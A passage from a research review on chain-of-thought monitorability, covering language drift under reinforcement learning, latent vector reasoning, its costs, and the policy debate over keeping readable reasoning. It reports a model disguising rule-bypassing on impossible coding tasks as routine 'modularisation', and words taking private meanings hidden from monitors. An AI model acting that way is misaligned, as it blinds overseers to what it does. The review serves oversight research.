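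An overseer could probably work this out from enough examples. If "plus" had taken on the same use, the notes would look more normal, so the change would be harder to notice.

Building latent thoughts from fixed word embeddings, as Latent-SFT does, doesn't prevent the words from losing their ordinary meaning. The later layers determine what the model does with the vector for "dog", and further training can change those layers.

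### Drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the answer puts no limit on how far the reasoning text can move from human language. They define

drift = average over questions of KL(human, model)

Here "human" and "model" are the probabilities that people and the model assign to each combination of reasoning text and answer. A model could write the reasoning that people are least likely to write, follow it with the right answer and still earn the full reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of written solutions does limit how far the model's reasoning can drift from the way people write, because the model has to keep assigning reasonable probability to those solutions.

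The proofs cover what training allows, so Sullivan and Koller also tested what it does in practice. They trained three small models on GSM8k, either by fine-tuning on written solutions or by reinforcement learning on final answers, with five runs of each. They then cut off the models' reasoning at various points and had three other models predict the answer from the partial text, without seeing the question. Less accurate predictions would mean the text was harder to follow.

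| Model | Accuracy before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 |

A negative gap means that reinforcement learning produced the less legible text. The gaps barely changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. They think Qwen didn't drift because it could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while the other two models had to find new ways of working. They tested only three models on one set of problems, so some other difference between the models could also explain this. The measure is also affected by style, since a text that gives its last number later is harder to predict from.

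In one of their examples, John takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", took off $30 and correctly answered $70. The problem doesn't give the cost of the dog. In another problem, the model needed to subtract 2 from 25 and wrote "2 − 25 = 23". These could be careless sentences rather than settled new meanings, but they show that the reward doesn't correct a misused word when the answer is right.

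The drift also differed from run to run. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse than fine-tuned models at following text from other runs of the same model. A developer therefore can't assume that a second copy trained on the same problems can follow the first copy's text.

Older experiments showed clearer changes in meaning. Sullivan and Koller cite 2020 work by Lazaridou and colleagues in which word meanings shifted as small language models learned to play games that required describing things to each other.

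### Mixed languages and illegible passages

The best-known case in a large model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) trained it by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The researchers think this happened because the starting model had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

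A Chinese word in an English sentence can keep its dictionary sense, so mixing languages does not in itself change what the words mean. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people mix languages too, and an overseer can translate such text. The case does show that the reward did not constrain which language the model used.

Some passages are harder to explain. Sullivan and Koller reproduce reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". OpenAI's o3 also repeated odd words in its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a study by Schoen and colleagues that found frontier reasoning models using words in ways that seem unnatural to people.

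Such words could be noise, or they could help the model in a way readers can't see. Jose tested this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing the illegible parts made the models considerably less accurate, which suggests that the models used them. But removing any text from the middle of a solution may disrupt a model. Removing the same amount of readable text would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from that disruption. Even a clear result would show only that the illegible passages help, not what their words mean to the model.

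### Wording in the newest models

Developers' reports from 2026 describe reasoning that is still mostly readable but getting harder to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than earlier models' reasoning, with more jargon. Sullivan and Koller give an example of Claude's style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. This style is a nuisance to read, but a programmer can decode it.

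Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but called its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". They also say that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents put plain-language versions next to the agents' original reasoning, presumably because the originals would have been hard for readers to understand.

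The largest reported drop in monitorability is in GPT-6 Astra, but changes in wording explain little of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed on several tests.

Wording did matter in a test with impossible coding tasks. Astra often described its way around the rules as normal code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. A monitor would have no reason to question an ordinary word like "modularisation". OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. Most of the gap on this test came from where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable.

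Legibility ratings would miss cases like this. Davies and Bearman recommend a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), scored by a language model that developers have checked against human ratings. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a text that is illegible or irrelevant. The sentence about the cost of the dog would score well on both measures because it's fluent and on topic.

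Rewording the text is a better test of meaning. If "dog" has its ordinary sense, replacing it with "hound" should not affect the model's accuracy. If the model instead uses "dog" as an instruction to double a number, accuracy should fall. Davies and Bearman recommend such paraphrasing tests for detecting hidden content.

Knowing the words' ordinary meanings also isn't enough to tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each written step affects the result, then tests whether the important steps can be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well when the final answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

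### Starting from readable examples

After R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. They first fine-tuned the starting model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, so that reinforcement learning would begin from a readable style. The table compares R1-Zero with three stages of R1 on two maths competitions, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

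| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| R1 after readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The version in the second row had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so its low scores should not be attributed to readability. The finished model, which is a fairer comparison, scored nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO and four below on GPQA, but higher on AIME and much higher on programming. Too much else changed between the two models to tell how much the readable examples reduced performance.

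The examples also affect only the starting point of reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller's proof that drift has no limit holds for any starting model, including one that writes perfectly clear English.

### Rewarding a consistent language

DeepSeek therefore added a reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The software adds this reward directly to the others. If a correct answer earns 1 point, switching a tenth of the words to another language loses 0.1 points, so the switch increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

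Guo and colleagues trained a model with and without this reward to measure its effect on performance. With the reward, maths results were about the same and programming results were slightly worse. They still often saw language mixing in the second round of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts came in several languages.

The reward also doesn't depend on what the words mean. "9 dog 18" gets the same reward as "9 twice 18", because "dog" and "twice" are both English words. An overseer can rely on the reward to keep the reasoning in one language, but not to keep the words to their dictionary meanings.

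### Penalising distance from the starting model

A more general method is to subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself:

objective = reward − β × KL(model, reference)

In the toy example, always writing "dog" where the reference model writes it 2% of the time gives a divergence of about 3.9, using natural logarithms. With β at 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalty would be about 0.004. Writing "dog" raises the expected reward by 0.1, so the penalty would be too small to prevent it.

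With β at 0.1, the best strategy would be to write "dog" only about 5% of the time. Accuracy would then stay at 60.5% instead of reaching 70%. The penalty cannot distinguish a private use of a word from any other improvement, so it limits both.

How often developers update the reference also matters. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from where it started. Even with β at 0.1, "dog" would reach 98% after eight updates if the developer let the model settle before each one. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps, and it mixed languages despite the penalty.

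Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, and they conclude that monitorability may have to decline as models improve. The proof supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because their definition of drift counts changes in the model's answers as well as in its reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning texts as they do, equally often, but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. By their measure, the model has drifted by about 3 bits, all from the change in answers.

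One reply is that if the same flawed reasoning now leads to correct answers, its meaning must have changed. But a model could also replace the flawed reasoning with correct reasoning in plain English. That would count as drift too, because people rarely write such reasoning, yet it would be easier to follow. Its proponents have not yet tested this result in experiments, so the trade-off between readable wording and accuracy remains unclear.

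### Keeping the reasoning text out of the reward

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make the reasoning less informative, because the model can learn to hide a bad intention instead of giving it up. Developers can avoid this by grading only what comes after the reasoning. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness, grading only the final summary, partly to interfere less with the reasoning. But it graded the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness.

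Keeping the reasoning text out of the reward avoids putting direct pressure on it, but also means that the reward does nothing to keep the words to their ordinary meanings. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its chain of thought, yet the model's monitorability still fell.

Developers could instead reward legibility without judging what the reasoning says. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that today's legibility is mostly a by-product of training and suggests rewarding it alongside correctness. One method it proposes is to have a weaker model continue from the stronger model's reasoning. A weaker model that had never learned to read "dog" as "twice" would get less help from "9 dog", so the stronger model would get a higher reward for writing "9 twice". The paper leaves this to future work, so the method's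 drawbacks are unknown. The weaker model might also solve easy problems without the reasoning, and its success would then be weak evidence that the words kept their ordinary meaning.

### Can decodable latent thoughts survive reinforcement learning?

An auxiliary decoding loss ties latent thoughts to text only while it remains part of training. If a developer removes the loss and then rewards only correct answers, the thoughts can drift from that text, just as written words can drift from their ordinary meaning. The SIM-CoT and SELR experiments don't show whether this happens, because they didn't train the models further without the loss.

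FLaRe's second training stage comes closer to testing whether the words keep their ordinary meaning. The model's thoughts stayed as readable as before, but its answers followed them less often. This was still a milder test than reinforcement learning on answers alone, because the frozen decoder helped choose which solutions the model learned from.

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their codes, but one of their rewards favoured helpful decoded text, so their results don't show what happens when training rewards only the answer.

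To test directly whether the words keep their meaning, researchers could take a model trained with a decoding loss, save a frozen copy of its decoder, and train the model further on correct answers alone. They would then read the model's thoughts with the old decoder and with a new one fitted to the same thoughts. If only the new decoder recovered the right steps, the thoughts would still contain the information, but in a different code. The researchers would also have to repeat the swap test, because the old decoder might still produce fluent, plausible steps after the answers had stopped depending on them, which would be the worst outcome for an overseer.

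## What does reasoning in words cost in accuracy, speed and expressive power?

The main disadvantage of reasoning in words is that it takes longer. A model that reasons in vectors can finish in far fewer steps, but in most published comparisons it is less accurate than the same model writing its steps out. Making vector reasoning readable has often not hurt performance compared with leaving it unconstrained. In theory, vectors also let a model search many paths at once, though pretrained models have mostly not learned to do this.

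### How much can one step carry?

Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits. Its hidden state has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 times as much.

The model can use only a small part of this capacity. Later layers respond to very similar vectors in nearly the same way, so most of the fine detail makes no difference. Butt and colleagues, for example, trained models on soft tokens with added noise about a third as large as a typical embedding. With that much noise, a standard formula from information theory limits each number to ½ × log₂(1 + 3²), or about 1.7 bits, so the whole vector could carry about 3,400 bits.

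The model also has to learn to use the capacity of each thought. In Llama 3.2 1B, Latent-SFT, the word-mixture method, replaced 56 written tokens with about 10 thoughts. Each thought replaced about 5.5 tokens, which carry at most 93 bits, or less than 0.3% of a thought's nominal capacity. The thoughts may have carried more information than that, but the model's accuracy provides no evidence that they did.

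Sampling a token also discards less information than the comparison suggests, because attention carries the middle layers' results forward and the model is usually almost certain which token comes next. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of about 0.26 bits in QwQ-32B's soft tokens, and a lower average in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At most steps, the top token therefore carries nearly as much information as the full list of probabilities.

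### A theorem about parallel search

The best theoretical case for vectors concerns problems with many paths to try. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study graph reachability in *Reasoning by Superposition*. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way links. The model receives all the links, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must identify which candidate can be reached from the start. ProsQA puzzles have this form, with one link for each statement such as "Every bompus is a wumpus".

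In their construction, each latent thought is a sum of node embeddings:

thought c = (sum of embeddings of all nodes within c links of the start) ÷ √(number of those nodes)

Suppose the links are S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, D→E and F→G. The start is S and the candidates are E and G.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
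| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |

The first layer copies the two nodes of each link onto the token that marks the link. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose first node it already contains, and adds the second node. The MLP then removes small weights on other nodes and evens out the rest. After three thoughts, E has a weight of 0.41 and G has none, so the model answers E.

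A model that samples one word at a time might choose A, reach the dead end at C and have to go back. It could instead write out every node it reaches, but that would take five words rather than three vectors.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve any such problem up to a fixed size in about D thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the number of links between the two nodes that are furthest apart. The proof assumes that every node has its own token and that all the embeddings are at right angles. Such embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but Llama 3.2 1B has about 63 tokens per dimension.

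Embeddings that are only roughly at right angles to each other may be good enough for small searches. In 2,048 dimensions, the overlaps between random directions add noise of about 0.02 when the model checks whether a thought contains a node. A thought holding 100 nodes gives each a weight of 0.1, which would stand out from the noise. With 2,000 nodes, the weight would be no larger than the noise.

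In the best known result for written reasoning, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph with 100 nodes would take roughly 10,000 steps, while its diameter is at most 99. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs this many, and Zhu and colleagues list the question as future work. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a very broad class of problems if it writes enough steps. The theorem is therefore about how quickly a model can solve these puzzles, and doesn't identify any that written reasoning can't solve.

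Reasoning in words also has a theoretical advantage. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites work finding that written steps remain better for problems where a model must approximate a solution by random sampling.

### Do trained models learn the search?

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhu and colleagues used Coconut's stages to train a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. Models of the same size solved about 75%, whether they used written steps or none, and a twelve-layer model with written steps solved 83%. The training data included only one correct path per puzzle, but the model's continuous thoughts also contained the other nodes the search had reached.

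Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that pretrained models, by contrast, answered ProsQA puzzles almost equally well without their continuous thoughts. Coconut's advantage over written steps also shrank as models grew. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with Coconut and 85.3% with written steps, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 100% and 98.3%. The larger model can apparently solve nearly all of these puzzles in words, which leaves little for parallel search to improve.

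*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that latent models can learn a real search. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer model from scratch on puzzles of 3 to 6 steps, then tested them on puzzles of 7 to 12. The two latent versions, which learned from final answers alone and used six thoughts, did best on the longer puzzles. The version with written steps did worst on these, although it had scored well on the shorter ones.

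The written version tended to use a shortcut, choosing its first step by counting the links into and out of each option, and changing those counts changed its answers. The latent versions were much less sensitive to such changes. However, the written version had to produce longer solutions than any in its training data, while the latent versions always used six thoughts.

In one latent version, the answer step had access to the thoughts but not the question. Cheng and Zhang swapped thoughts between pairs of puzzles that differed in one link along the path. Swapping an early thought was enough to change the answer if the differing link was near the start, but only later thoughts had this effect if it was further along, as one would expect from a step-by-step search. Withholding the question from the answer step also prevents the model from bypassing its thoughts and answering directly from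 the question, as many models in earlier experiments did.

### Three separate costs

Replacing words with vectors may reduce accuracy, making the vectors readable may reduce it further, and training a reader takes extra computation. Published comparisons often mix these effects. The first five rows of the table compare written steps with latent reasoning, and the rest compare ordinary models or latent thoughts with more readable versions.

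| Baseline | Compared with | Model | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Coconut | GPT-2 Small, 124M | School arithmetic | 41.6% → 33.1% |
| Written steps | CODI with SIM-CoT | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8k | 71.7% → 64.1% |
| Written steps | Codes | Qwen3-VL-4B | GSM8k | 81.2% → 63.3% |
| Written steps | FLaRe | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8k | 62.5% → 59.1% |
| Written steps | Latent-SFT | Llama 3.2 1B | Four arithmetic sets | 53.8% → 55.8% |
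| Raw hidden states | Word mixtures (Latent-SFT) | Llama 3.2 1B | Four arithmetic sets | 47.7% → 55.8% |
| Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | GPT-2, 124M | GSM8k | 36.6% → 44.8% |
| CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8k | 61.1% → 64.1% |
| Ordinary attention | Codebook in each attention head | Pythia, 410M | Next-token prediction | 50.5% → 46.7% |
| Ordinary training | Loss on all layers (LayerSkip) | Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 66.5% → 60.5% |

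Models that reasoned in vectors instead of words (latent reasoning) were 3 to 18 percentage points less accurate in four of the first five rows. They took far fewer steps, which accounts for all the time they saved, because each latent thought needs a full pass through the layers, just as a token does. On one set of maths questions, SELR answered almost nine times as fast as a model that wrote out its solutions. Some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the latent thoughts, since models trained on equal data sometimes did as well without them.

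**Readable or unconstrained vectors.** Making the thoughts more readable raised accuracy in the sixth, seventh and eighth rows. Latent-SFT's constraint keeps each thought close to the word embeddings that the model's first layers learned to process. SIM-CoT gives every thought its own target, so the model doesn't have to learn what each thought should contain from one error at the end.

However, SIM-CoT requires solutions already broken into steps. Higher accuracy also doesn't mean people can follow the thoughts, since Latent-SFT's top words were unintelligible.

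The methods in the last two rows differ from the others because they constrain states that the model uses for everything it does. A codebook limits how much information each attention head can pass on, and LayerSkip makes the middle layers predict the next word as well as prepare information for later layers. Constraining only the latent thoughts leaves the rest of the network unconstrained.

Tuned lenses need the least compute of the trained readers, since a full set takes under an hour to train. SIM-CoT needs a decoder as large as the reasoning model, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need two extra copies of the model.

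Reading the thoughts also takes computation, because decoding every thought means generating much of the text that the model skipped. An overseer who wants to read everything would therefore save little computation. The decoder can run after the user has received an answer, or only on a sample of conversations.

Latent reasoning can also take a lot of time and computation to train. A model can process a whole written solution in one pass, because the training data supplies every token in advance, but it usually has to compute latent thoughts one after another. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model ten times larger. It also describes latent reasoning models as "fragile and difficult to optimize".

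### How large are the models trained this way from the start?

Most models in the table learned latent reasoning only after learning to write, which may have limited how well they used it. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and Ouro, with 2.6 billion, are looped models and among the largest public models built for latent reasoning from the start. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro. According to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), Ouro competes with mainstream open models, but running looped models for more loops doesn't reliably improve their answers.

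OpenAI's Astra reportedly loops some of its layers, which would make it a much larger example. Hashim explains that looping is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compare such designs. The measure, which builds on work at Google DeepMind, is the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through ordinary text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

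depth = layers × (4 × log₂(hidden state length) + log₂(text length) + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Writing a longer chain of thought barely changes this, because the count starts again at each token. With 1,000 latent thoughts in a row, it would be nearly 7 million.

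Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, finds that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown little in recent years. Looping falls in between. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, but a developer can easily add more loops. Redwood estimates that even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary growth, so OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is less reassuring than it sounds.

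### What developers say

OpenAI says it wants to keep written reasoning useful for oversight but expects to rely on it less. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good.

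Pachocki nevertheless writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. All of this can happen even if developers don't deliberately switch to latent reasoning.

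OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain, and that some architectural changes help them reason without writing out their steps. It expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that directly access a model's internal states. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical online essay, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan yet.

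Other developers have said less about architecture, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also discuss monitorability in the reports they publish with new models.

### Should developers preserve readable reasoning?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include researchers at several competing developers, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Some people want a firmer rule. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that Astra's design, if reported correctly, might be the biggest setback for AI safety so far. Hashim explains that part of the worry is the precedent, since other companies may follow if one gives up some monitorability for performance.

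The case for preserving written reasoning depends most on the claim that models need it. Korbak argues that a transformer has to write down its reasoning on difficult tasks because it can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. If planning a serious crime is difficult enough, some of the plan should then appear in the text.

This is right about the architecture, but the tasks that count as difficult change over time. Models with about the same depth can learn to do more in each pass, and OpenAI's results suggest that they are doing so. Even when a model has to write something down, it may not use words with their ordinary meanings. It could use "dog" to stand for an intermediate result, for example. Korbak's other main premise is that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when instructed to, and OpenAI's findings on control suggest that this is becoming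 less true too.

Supporters of latent reasoning reply that the text only ever showed part of a model's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens. Some of the evidence is good, such as experiments in which hidden states contained an answer before the model had written it. Wang also cites the success of continuous latent reasoning on search tasks, but this evidence is weaker because in pretrained models that success mostly didn't depend on the latent thoughts. Wang accepts that written reasoning is easier to monitor when harmful behaviour requires step-by-step computation, which is the case Korbak cares about most.

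Even if most reasoning is latent, that alone wouldn't make it safe to remove the text. Supporters of removing it would also need to show that people could read a few compressed thoughts as reliably as a long text. They point out that written reasoning may become unreadable anyway, and that an overseer would have less to inspect in a handful of vectors.

The best arithmetic results give this claim some support. On problems it could solve, the first version of FLaRe gave answers that followed swapped thoughts nearly as often as the answers of a model with written steps followed swapped text. But earlier latent methods did much worse, and in the hint experiment SIM-CoT's decoder barely helped a monitor detect that a hint had changed the answer. No latent method has yet matched written reasoning as a source of evidence about misbehaviour in a large model.

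The prediction that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway now looks less certain too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage needs no labels, and because it uses no monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool one. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to compress its reasoning and one trained against a monitor. However, the reward doesn't require ordinary words, since "9 dog 18" can be just as informative about the answer 21 as "9 twice 18".

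Developers could report on their models whichever side is right. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an EU code of practice turns the request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing with the EU's AI Office. Redwood wants companies to publish the depth of their models as well, since they can calculate it before training. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

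Redwood's rules for what counts as readable exclude mixtures of tokens, Coconut's thoughts and any state that training adjusts by passing gradients through it. If a developer adopted Latent-SFT or SIM-CoT, the model's latent thoughts would therefore still not count, even though these methods make them more readable. Written reasoning does count, even if reinforcement learning has made it illegible in practice.
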